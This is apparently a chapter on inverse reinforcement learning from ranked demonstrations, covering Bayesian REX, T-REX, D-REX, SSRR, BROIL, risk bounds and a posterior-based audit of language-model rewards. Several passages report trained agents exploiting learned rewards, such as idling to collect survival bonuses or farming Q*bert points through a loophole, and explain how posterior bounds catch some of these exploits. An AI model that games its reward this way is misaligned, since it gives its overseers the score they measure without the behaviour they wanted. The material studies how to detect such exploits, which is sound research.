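Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with standard Bayesian IRL in 100 random grids of 6 by 6 squares, where planning is cheap enough for both methods. Each grid had four features that were either present or absent in a square, with known locations and random weights. The agent could move in four directions, every run lasted 20 steps, and β was 50 for both methods. After sampling, they computed the best policy for the average reward and measured how far its value fell short of the optimum:

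| Method and data | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, optimal runs | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random runs | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, random runs | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal runs ranked above random ones | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

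Ten ranked random runs were as useful as ten optimal ones. The agent in the random runs moved aimlessly, so Bayesian REX learned about the reward only from the ranking. With two or five runs, the optimal demonstrations were far better, as they were in Larian and colleagues' tests with limited feedback.

Standard Bayesian IRL did badly with random runs, no matter how many it was given. Its β of 50 corresponds to a demonstrator who almost never errs, so it searched for a reward that would make the random moves sensible. A low β would have been fairer, but random moves give no information about the reward without a ranking.

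Brown and colleagues also tried a version of Bayesian IRL that can learn from bad examples. They gave it 20 ranked runs, with the top ones labelled good and the bottom ones bad. Its smallest shortfall was 0.843, using the top and bottom 10%, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX with the same runs. When half were labelled good and half bad, its shortfall rose to 2.111. Sorting runs into two groups discards the order within each group, and the better half of a set of random runs is still mostly poor behaviour.

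Standard Bayesian IRL does better than Bayesian REX when all the demonstrations are optimal. Bayesian REX needs a ranking, so Brown and colleagues generated random runs and ranked every demonstration above them. With two demonstrations, their shortfalls were close, at 0.051 for Bayesian REX and 0.045 for Bayesian IRL. With 30 demonstrations, the shortfall of Bayesian REX was nearly six times that of Bayesian IRL. More pairs of this kind only add evidence that the expert is better than a random agent. They don't show what makes the best route better than a fairly good one, whereas each optimal action does.

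Someone with a few good demonstrations, a model of the environment and a quick way to plan should therefore use standard Bayesian IRL. Bayesian REX suits imperfect runs that someone can rank, and problems where planning is slow. The grids made its task easier in some respects, though, because the features were correct, the rankings contained no mistakes, and equal run lengths meant that a constant reward per step couldn't affect the order.

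### Atari scores

For each of five Atari games, Brown and colleagues ranked twelve demonstrations from partly trained agents by their true scores. They hid the on-screen score and number of lives so that the network couldn't simply use them. The sampler took 200,000 steps. They then used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train one agent on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable reward, for 50 million frames each.

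The table shows average true scores over 30 games. GAIL is trained to imitate the demonstrator's behaviour and can't use rankings, so it received ten runs comparable to the best demonstration.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
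| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 747.3 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

Both versions of Bayesian REX scored higher than the best demonstration in every game, though the version that used the most probable reward did so by only six points in Seaquest. The better version beat T-REX in three of the five games, so sampling a whole posterior didn't reduce performance much. The comparison slightly favors T-REX because, according to Brown, its figures are the best of three training runs.

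The averages cover 30 games by a trained agent, so they don't show how much the result would vary if someone trained the agent again. The workshop version suggests that it could vary a lot. That version used the same demonstrations and rankings, but took features from T-REX alone and scaled the weights differently. For the average reward, Brown and Niekum report a Beam Rider score of 878.7, which is below the best demonstration's score and less than a sixth of the later figure. But in Seaquest, the earlier version scored 967.3, well above the later score.

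Enduro has the largest gap between the average and the most probable reward, 487.7 compared with 135.0. A plausible explanation is that a single sampled reward function has arbitrary values in the 53 or more directions that the ranking doesn't constrain, and an agent trained on it will pursue those values too. Across many samples, the arbitrary parts tend to cancel out. This would favour the average reward, whereas the most probable reward usually did better in Choi and Kim's experiments.

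But the evidence for this gap is inconsistent. Two tables in the appendix give the same Enduro scores with the labels swapped, which gives the most probable reward 487.7. A separate evaluation of the two agents agrees with the main table, with 496.7 for the average reward and 133.6 for the most probable one. Yet the accompanying text describes the most probable reward as better. In the workshop version, the most probable reward scored 569.7 and the average reward 450.1. Most of the later tables support the average reward, but comparing one pair of agents in one game isn't enough to determine which reward to optimise.

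## What can be done with a distribution over rewards?

Training an agent on the average or most probable reward reduces the posterior to a single reward function. The full set of samples also shows how much a policy's expected return varies across plausible reward functions, which is useful to know before deploying the policy.

### Judging a policy before using it

Bayesian REX turns this disagreement into a cautious estimate of a policy's return:

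1. Run the policy many times (100 times in the Atari tests) and average its feature totals. Call the result Φ.
2. Stack the sampled weight vectors into a matrix W, one per row, and compute WΦ. Each entry is the policy's average return under one sampled reward.
3. Sort the entries and take the one that is 5% of the way up from the bottom.

This 5th percentile is the policy's value at risk (VaR). If the posterior is right, there is a 95% probability that the true return is at least this high. The calculation takes little compute because the policy has to run only once for all the rewards. With 64 features and the 9,750 samples that remain after discarding and thinning, it takes 624,000 multiplications.

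For the household robot, the posterior from the owner's full ranking (B over A over C) gives these estimates:

| Plan | Average return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run B | 0.51 | −1.6 |
| Repeat run A | 0.12 | −2.9 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |

Run B has the best average but a poor 5th percentile, because the ranking left a 33% chance that the owner dislikes deliveries.

Brown and colleagues point out that the bound depends on good features, a sampler that explores the posterior quickly and accurate rankings. It also depends on the prior and β. The 95% figure is an average over the owners who are plausible under the prior, so it is not a guarantee for an owner with unusual tastes.

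*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) introduced this approach. It used unranked demonstrations and bounded a policy's loss, the gap between its return and the best possible return under each sampled reward. This requires planning for every sample. The bound also includes a margin for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 independent samples, the 95th percentile is the 950th smallest loss, but the formula uses the 961st. With 80 samples, it uses the second largest. Bayesian REX omits this margin, although its sampler may produce few independent samples.

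In 200 random grids of 9 by 9 squares, the true loss was below the bound 98% of the time. The bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire exceeded the true loss by 143 and 48 in the same cases, and would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the new bound is after one. The comparison favors the new bound because the older one has to hold for every possible weight vector, however implausible. The new bound was often too low when the learner's confidence in a careless demonstrator was too high.

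A driving experiment by Brown and Niekum shows why it matters how plausible a reward is. After one demonstration of safe driving, they compared a driver who avoided collisions but preferred the right lane, one who ignored other cars, and one who tried to hit them. A bound based on the worst conceivable reward ranked the driver who avoided collisions last, because this driver's choice of lanes differed most from the demonstration. The bound based on the posterior ranked all three correctly.

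### Catching exploits in Atari games

In the Atari tests, Brown and colleagues evaluated four players, A to D, from successive stages of training on the true score. They added a policy that does nothing at all. In Beam Rider, doing nothing keeps the game going until the emulator stops it:

| Policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
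| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The idle policy has the highest average return of the five. It averages only 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for player D, but it accumulates that reward for almost 100,000 steps. This length also magnifies any disagreement among the sampled reward functions. A reward of −0.016 per step for doing nothing is enough to produce the very low 5th percentile.

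The 5th percentile reveals an exploit only if at least 5% of the samples penalise it. In Seaquest, fewer did, so the idle policy had a 5th percentile of 842.5 despite scoring no points, while no real player's was above 25.4. The repair is easy, but someone has to suspect the exploit first. Adding one ranked clip of 3,000 idle steps and sampling again lowered the idle policy's 5th percentile to −578.2.

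Breakout produced the opposite error as well. The table includes an agent trained on the most probable reward, which played very well, and a policy that never releases the ball:

| Policy | 5th percentile | 5th percentile after two more ranked runs | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| D | 6.2 | 17.1 | 41.2 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | −370.2 | 289.1 | 401.0 |
| Never releases the ball | 1.0 | −13.5 | 0.0 |

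At first, the best player looked by far the riskiest, and a policy that never released the ball looked slightly safer than player A. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so none of the ranked runs showed the top layers of bricks being broken. The rankings were consistent with the person wanting those bricks left alone. A poor percentile can therefore mean either that a policy exploits the reward or just that it does something new. This is awkward because the method's main attraction is learning to play better than the demonstrations.

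The two extra runs came from the trained agent, ranked best, and the idle policy, ranked worst. The corrected figures show that the posterior responds to added rankings. They are weak evidence that the bound would work on another unfamiliar policy, because the ranking already included the correct positions of these two.

The bound can also overrate a policy trained on the inferred reward. Brown and colleagues evaluated several Beam Rider agents on their first 2,000 steps of play. An agent trained on the true score earned 2,135 points, and one trained on the inferred reward earned 649. Their 5th percentiles were 19.5 and 38.1, so the bound ranked the worse agent higher. Training on the inferred reward in effect favors behavior that the posterior overvalues, so evaluating the agent with the same posterior is a lenient test.

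The bound did better on games played by one of the researchers. In Beam Rider, they played well, played badly, tried to get shot, and pretended to play by moving and shooting while avoiding hitting enemies. All four games lasted 1,000 steps:

| Style of play | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| Bad | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
| Pretending | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
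| Seeking enemy fire | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The order is right, which suggests that the learned reward depends on hitting enemies and not just on appearing active. In the driving game Enduro, good driving ranked first and deliberate ramming last on the same measures, though even good driving had a 5th percentile of −113.2. These are spot checks, since there was only one recording of each style. In Space Invaders, the 5th percentile, like the average, was misleadingly higher for the long game spent hiding (39.0) than for the shorter one spent shooting (25.9).

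Substitutes for a posterior that need less computation were unreliable in other ways. An ensemble of five separately trained T-REX networks correctly rated the idle Seaquest policy as terrible, but it also predicted a higher return for player A than for the three better players. Another substitute, which switches off random parts of a single network to imitate uncertainty, gave the idle policy in Breakout a 5th percentile return of 3,912, compared with 28.5 for player D.

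### Choosing the next question

The extra Breakout runs were questions that the researchers chose by hand. Active learning uses the posterior to choose them.

The household robot, for instance, could ask whether its owner prefers run B to nothing at all. Under the posterior, the chance of a yes is 60%. A yes would raise B's average return from 0.51 to 0.96 and its 5th percentile from −1.6 to −0.9. A no would lower the average to −0.17, and the robot would do better to stay in the kitchen. The question is useful because both answers are quite likely and a no would change the plan.

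In their 2019 paper on risk-aware active learning, Brown and colleagues choose questions by how much the robot stands to lose. Their method, ActiveVaR, works from unranked demonstrations:

1. Sample reward functions and find the best policy for the most probable one.
2. For each possible starting state, calculate the policy's loss under every sampled reward, and take the 95th percentile.
3. Ask the person for the right action in the state where this figure is highest.
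4. Add the answer to the data, sample again, and repeat until the highest figure falls below a chosen limit.

Earlier methods were mostly designed to reduce uncertainty itself. One, by Lopes and colleagues, queries the state where the samples differ most over the best action. This can waste queries, since the samples may differ over two actions that are nearly as good as each other. In one small grid, that method made a second query next to some blue squares, although the agent couldn't avoid blue from any state on that side. ActiveVaR queried yellow squares, where the answer could change the route. It also reduced the policy's loss faster in grids with 48 features.

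The person can instead watch the robot act from its riskiest state and mark which parts of the run were good or bad. Like ranking, this only requires the person to judge the task, not perform it. An earlier method called ARC, which looks for the run expected to give the most information, learned more from each critique. But ARC took 866 seconds to choose a run and ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds, so ActiveVaR is more practical when a person is waiting for the next run.

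The limit in step 4 ties the decision to stop asking to the robot's performance. But it is only as reliable as the posterior, and a robot whose posterior is too narrow will stop too soon. More recent work applies active learning to language models. For example, Melo and colleagues (2024) use it to choose which comparisons between a model's answers to collect.

### Acting cautiously

An agent must sometimes act before it gets another answer. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the example of a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road. The car should treat the object as a hazard, whereas a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor can carry on. Optimising the average reward ignores this difference, as does optimising for the worst conceivable reward, which leads to a car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

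Their method, BROIL, lets the user choose a compromise by maximising

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst samples, such as the lowest 5%. The weight λ runs from 0 (only CVaR counts) to 1 (only the average counts). Repeating run B has an average return of 0.51 and a CVaR of about −1.8, while both are 0 for staying in the kitchen. The robot therefore delivers the cups only if λ is above 0.78.

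CVaR has two advantages over the 5th percentile. The percentile ignores how bad things get below it, so two policies can share a 5th percentile of −1 even if one has a worst case of −2 and the other −1,000. It is also very hard to optimise. CVaR can be written as

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (average of max(0, σ − return)) / 0.05]

where the best σ is roughly the 5th percentile. BROIL describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Every sampled return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so finding the best policy becomes a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. This requires a finite list of states and known transition probabilities.

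*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removed both requirements. Its method, PG-BROIL, improves a policy by trial and error. After each batch of runs, it computes the policy's return under every sampled reward and finds σ. It then adjusts the policy to raise all the returns, giving extra weight to those at or below σ. With λ = 0.5 and a 5% tail, a reward function in the tail counts 21 times as much as one outside it. The method needs more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning but no more experience of the environment. Javed and colleagues report that it outperformed leading imitation methods when the demonstrations were ambiguous, and that it can use posteriors from ranked runs.

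The cautious choice depends on the baseline. BROIL can also measure a policy's return relative to the demonstrator's under each sampled reward. If the robot takes run B, its best run, as the demonstration, repeating it has a relative return of exactly 0 under every reward. Staying in the kitchen has a 5th-percentile relative return of about −2.0, because the owner may badly want the cups. A cautious robot therefore repeats run B under this measure, although it would stay in the kitchen if judged by absolute return.

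Another advantage of the relative measure is that subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels any potential-based shaping. An absolute percentile includes the shaping, even though it doesn't affect which policy is better. But comparing a policy with the demonstrator makes sense only if the demonstrator is a reasonable standard, which may not be the case when the ranked demonstrations are poor.

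### Auditing a language model

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies a posterior over rewards to language models to find out what objective training has given a model and how certain an auditor can be about the answer.

They began with models whose objective they knew. For each of seven models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, they used reinforcement learning to make a copy less toxic, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. The original and the trained copy then continued the same prompts, from a public collection of 99,000, by about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Every pair of continuations counts as a comparison that the trained copy's text wins. The reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the model's own internal representation of the text, and the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model again. The audit has three stages:

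1. Infer a posterior over the weights, using a variational approximation that treats each weight as independent and normally distributed.
2. Update the posterior over five rounds of new data, check whether it narrows, and test whether its uncertainty identifies unfamiliar text.
3. Train the original model on the average inferred reward, and compare the result with training on the true classifier.

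On toxicity, the inferred reward picked the trained copy's text in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for the 8-billion-parameter one. On helpfulness, both models reached about 73%. Bou and colleagues also describe the probabilities as well calibrated, but the smaller Llama's Brier score of 0.053 is too low for a model that is wrong in 25% of pairs. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and each wrong pick has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the score should be at least 0.06. The accuracy and the score must come from different predictions, perhaps because the researchers rescaled the probabilities before scoring them.

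The posterior narrowed, as measured by the log-determinant of its covariance, which falls as the volume of plausible weights shrinks. For the smaller Llama, it was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five sequential rounds. The difference looks large because it adds up over every weight. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's representation of a text, the typical weight became about 16% more certain.

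The narrowing is also weaker evidence than it appears, because this type of model can't do anything else. At the best fit, each round changes the variance v of a weight according to

1 / v(new) = 1 / v(old) + α² × Σ (average of p(1 − p)) × d²

where the sum runs over the pairs, p is the predicted probability that the trained copy's text wins, d is the difference in that feature, and α plays the role of β. The added term is never negative, so the variance can't grow, even if someone assigns the winners by coin toss. Bou and colleagues treat an expanding posterior as a warning of conflicting data, but a correctly fitted one would never give that warning.

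Splitting the data into rounds shouldn't help by itself either, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in five parts. Any extra certainty has to come from more data or from errors in the approximation. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 76% with one round and 75% with five, though the reward became better at classifying individual texts as toxic or non-toxic.

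Tests with misleading keywords give better support for keeping a whole distribution. The researchers inserted irrelevant words into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, the average inferred reward 0.63 to 0.70, and the variance of the reward across the posterior 0.86 to 0.88. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation is automatic, since the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features.

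In the third stage, the Llama model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true classifier. This is the paper's strongest result, because it tests the rewards by having a model optimise them. But the training used only the average reward at every round. An objective like BROIL's would also have used the uncertainty in the first round's reward, which might have discouraged the model from exploiting that reward.

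## Can the learner outperform the demonstrations?

An imitator tries to behave like the demonstrator, so the demonstrator's skill normally limits the imitator's performance. Ranked demonstrations show which changes in behaviour count as improvements, and a learner can take those changes further than any of the demonstrations do.

The household robot's three runs average two cups and one spill, which is worth 0.4 to the owner. A robot that imitates all three can expect about that much, and one that copies only run B gets 1.2. Suppose the robot could also deliver three cups without a spill, which nobody has demonstrated and which would be worth 1.8. Under the average weights from the owner's full ranking, 0.25 for a cup and −0.64 for a spill, this new run's return is 1.5 times run B's, so a robot that plans with these weights will try it.

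Every pair of weights that fits the ranking penalises spills, so the new run must be better than A, which also delivered three cups but had a spill. The new run is better than B only if the owner wants cups delivered, which is likely but not certain.

### T-REX

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, trained neural networks to extrapolate in this way. Their method, T-REX, uses a network to assign each state a reward and trains it to minimise a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the ranking with β = 1. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the better run's predicted return is 2 higher, 0.69 if the predicted returns are equal, and 2.13 if the better run's is 2 lower.

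Twelve runs form only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network, so T-REX trains on clips. It cuts clips of equal length from two runs and labels the one from the higher-ranked run as better. Some labels are wrong, since a poor player can have a good moment, but there are thousands of labels. In the Atari tests, the clip from the higher-ranked run had to start at least as late in the game as the other clip. This avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the start of a good one, and favours rewards that rise as the game progresses.

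The reward network needs only the states, not the demonstrator's actions. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an agent on the learned reward. For Atari, Brown and colleagues first rescaled every reward to between 0 and 1. Comparing clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step, so the rescaling sets it. Each extra step then earns a positive reward, which encourages the agent to stay alive.

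T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, including the five later used to test Bayesian REX. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Q*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 against the best demonstration's 800, but its learned reward predicted true scores poorly. The agent had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which no demonstration showed, so a high score doesn't prove that the learner understood what the demonstrator wanted.

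The other tests used simulated robots that have to move forward as fast as possible. The demonstrations came from the early stages of a program's training, and the table shows the distance travelled:

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranked by time | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 runs | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 runs | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 26.3 |
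| Hopper, worst 9 runs | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Ant, worst 12 runs | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Ant, worst 40 runs | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

In Hopper, T-REX came close to the 15.9 that an agent achieved with the true reward. GAIL also went more than twice as far as the best demonstration there, so imitation isn't strictly limited to the demonstrator's performance. But in Ant, T-REX improved only slightly when given better demonstrations and fell far short of the best one.

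For the column ranked by time, Brown and colleagues assumed that the program's later attempts were better than its earlier ones. In most cases, this worked about as well as the true ranking. But the program was training on the true reward, so the order of its attempts contained information about that reward. A person who practises without a score might stop improving or pick up bad habits.

Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of novice human players, ranked by score. It beat the best player in three of five games. In Video Pinball, for example, it scored 20,000 points against the best player's 4,210. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, while the best player scored 2,600.

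In another test, online workers ranked the program's Atari play by comparing pairs of videos. Their majority votes matched the true order for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Accuracy didn't determine which five, since T-REX succeeded at Beam Rider with 63% accuracy but failed at Pong with 80%.

### A sufficient condition

Theorem 1 in the D-REX paper by Brown and colleagues gives a condition under which a learner is certain to do better than its demonstrations. It assumes a linear reward whose weights have absolute values that add up to at most 1. The true reward of each state is the learned reward plus an error, and ε is the largest size of that error in any state. The learned policy then beats the average return of the demonstrations if

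optimal return − average return of the demonstrations > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

The policy-learning error, ε_Φ, is the largest difference in any discounted feature total between the learned policy and the truly optimal one.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of at most 0.05 per state, the discounted errors along an endless run add up to at most 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5. The learned reward could underestimate the optimal policy's return by 0.5 and overestimate the learned policy's return by 0.5, for a combined error of 1.0. The learner is therefore guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of optimal by more than 1.0 plus the policy-learning error. This requirement is modest if rewards lie between −1 and 1, since returns at this discount can then differ by up to 20.

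The policy-learning term, ε_Φ, is larger than it needs to be. If reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward, that policy does at least as well under the learned reward as the policy that is optimal under the true reward. Only the 2ε / (1 − γ) term is then necessary. As the theorem stands, ε_Φ can be large even when reinforcement learning works perfectly, because a slightly wrong reward can lead the agent to very different states from those the optimal policy visits.

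The theorem explains why a learner can outperform the demonstrator, but it can't be used to predict whether one will, because checking its condition requires the true reward, which is unknown. The condition also depends on the largest reward error in any state. If the learned reward is off by 1 in a single unfamiliar state, even one the agent never visits, the right-hand side rises to at least 20, which no demonstrator's shortfall can exceed. A worse demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, but the learned reward then has to extrapolate further, so its errors are likely to grow too.

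Beating the average is also a weak test when the demonstrations vary in quality. A household robot with a return of 0.5 would beat the average of its three runs, but it would get a higher return by repeating run B.

### Making a ranking by adding noise

D-REX applies T-REX to demonstrations that nobody has ranked:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run the copy at several noise levels. At a level of 25%, for example, the program replaces the copy's choice with a random action a quarter of the time.
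3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train an agent on it.

For Atari, Brown and colleagues made 20 runs at each of five noise levels between 2% and 100%. Comparing runs across noise levels suggests which features matter. If noise makes the household robot spill more and deliver less, the learned reward will tend to penalise spills and favour deliveries. A feature that is equally common at every noise level, such as disturbing the sleeping dog, is probably irrelevant, but the demonstrator could also care about it if noise doesn't affect it.

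The method assumes that the copy is clearly better than random behaviour and that noise makes it steadily worse. To support this, Brown and colleagues calculate how often the noisy copy chooses a non-optimal action. If there are many actions and the copy is right 60% of the time, the share of non-optimal actions rises from 40% without noise to 70% with half noise and 100% with full noise. But the calculation counts all mistakes equally, and some reduce the return more than others. Their formal performance bound doesn't resolve this, because it only limits a policy's return to the optimal return plus a positive amount, and no policy can exceed the optimal return anyway. Their experiments are better evidence. In two robot tasks and seven Atari games, average performance fell almost steadily as they added noise.

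The table compares D-REX with the demonstrations and with other methods. The last column is for an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it did:

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Copying | GAIL | 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
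| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, failing only in Pong. Its Q*bert score came from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, an agent given a constant reward also beat the best demonstration, although that reward contained no information about the demonstrator. The scores in Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that D-REX learned something about the task, because an agent can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing.

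A learner can also outperform the demonstrator in Beam Rider without ranked demonstrations. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) presents ILDE, an imitation method that encourages exploration. ILDE averaged 11,453 points, while its demonstrator averaged 1,918. It still scored 10,735 when random actions replaced half of the demonstrated actions.

The D-REX scores, like the T-REX scores, are from the best of three training runs. Picking the best run requires the true score, which a user with only demonstrations wouldn't have. Performance varied a good deal even within the chosen runs. In Hopper, the average score across 20 trials was 2,072, with a standard deviation of 1,574.

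The ranking also wasn't entirely automatic. Without manual additions, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen to collect it. So Brown and colleagues added four idle runs for each Atari game and ranked them last. This is sensible for a game, but they note that doing nothing may be the best choice in a very risky situation.

### How well does noise measure quality?

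D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that this discards information about how much worse each run is. They prove that, with three runs, D-REX's loss pushes the middle return to halfway between the other two. Runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise would get the same returns as runs with 0%, 50% and 100%. The proof treats each return as free to vary, but a network has to compute returns from the states in each run. A run with 1% noise contains nearly the same states as one with none, so the distortion is probably smaller in practice.

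Chen and colleagues measured how noise affected trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve, which fitted the data with an average R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit). D-REX's even spacing had an R² of 0.812. The comparison somewhat favors the curve because it has four adjustable parameters and the Atari tests used only five noise levels.

Their method, SSRR, estimates the curve for each task:

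1. Learn an initial reward and policy from the demonstrations with an existing imitation method.
2. Add noise to the policy, score the noisy runs with the initial reward, and fit an S-shaped curve to the scores.
3. Train a new reward network so that each run's return matches the curve at its noise level.

In HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, returns under SSRR's reward correlated with the true returns at 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97. D-REX's correlations were about 0.85 in HalfCheetah and 0.62 in Ant. For Hopper, the paper gives both 0.797 and −0.023, perhaps because the noisy runs came from different imitation methods. The SSRR policies improved on the demonstrations by 163%, 192% and 141%, compared with 49%, 89% and 39% for D-REX. A real robot trained with SSRR returned table-tennis balls 32% faster and with 40% more topspin than in its user's demonstrations.

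SSRR still relies on noise. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that noise does little harm while a robot is idle but a lot during a difficult manoeuvre. Noise also seldom produces behaviour that is worse than random. For example, a simulated cheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards does worse.

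Other tests tried to make worse policies by using fewer demonstrations, a smaller network or a stronger penalty on the network's weights. In HalfCheetah, the weight penalty gave a correlation of 0.996 and a policy that scored 8,022, against 1,246 for the best demonstration and 2,853 for SSRR. In Ant, all three versions scored about 950, or 61% of the best demonstration, while SSRR reached 3,944. Increasing the weight penalty also didn't reliably make policies worse. Policies with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, but one with a penalty of 10 acted at random.

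The learned reward's correlation with true returns poorly predicted the final policy's performance. In HalfCheetah, using fewer demonstrations gave an average correlation of 0.936 and a policy that scored 46% of the best demonstration. SSRR had almost the same average correlation, 0.941, but its policy scored 229%. The correlation was computed on existing runs, but reinforcement learning takes the agent to new states, where the reward may be wrong.

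### Ranking the moments within a demonstration

Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, instead assume that a person searching for something usually improves their position as they go, so later images in a scan are probably better than earlier ones. The method draws pairs of images from the same scan, labels the later one as better, and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to their rewards. A prior gives similar images similar rewards. The reward can therefore fall for a while during a scan, as it should when the person loses a good view and has to find it again.

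In a simulated grid where the demonstrator first had to search for the target, policies based on this reward had an average return of 7.42. A standard method that treats frequently visited states as valuable averaged 3.31, because a searching demonstrator spends much of the time in the wrong places. When the demonstrator went straight to the target, the two methods scored about the same, 9.51 and 9.58.

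Burke and colleagues guided a robot arm through ten ultrasound scans of a container of gel with a small lump of putty inside. Using the learned reward, the robot then searched for the lump on its own in 15 trials. Its final images had an average rating of 0.254, compared with 0.119 for the standard method of learning from the same scans, on a scale derived from people's comparisons of images. But the robot didn't outperform the demonstrator. Its images were noisier than a person's, partly because it couldn't spread the gel evenly.

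Time is a useful signal of quality here because the scan ends when the person has found a good view. But if each household run ended with a walk back to the kitchen, the robot would wrongly learn that the kitchen is the best place to be.

### Learning from recordings alone

T-REX and D-REX train their final agents by trial and error, which isn't always possible. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) work from a fixed set of recordings, such as a game company's records of players of varying skill. They rank some of the recordings, learn a reward with T-REX, and use it to label every recorded step. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to earn a high reward without straying far from the recorded actions.

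Across twelve robot datasets and a 3D game, TROFI's normalised scores totalled 1,051.9, compared with 616.4 for copying and 1,026.4 for the same algorithm with the true reward. Sestini and colleagues suggest that the learned reward did better than the true one because it makes long-term returns easier to predict. Simply rescaling the true reward also improved performance on one dataset.

The overall lead is doubtful, however, because the total uses the best result for each robot dataset from ranking 5%, 10%, 50% or all of the runs. When the same share is ranked in every dataset, the robot scores add up to between 960 and 987, slightly below the 992 for the true reward. That is still a good result for a method that is given only a ranking. Even ranking 5% of the runs, just ten in one dataset, gave a total of 963.

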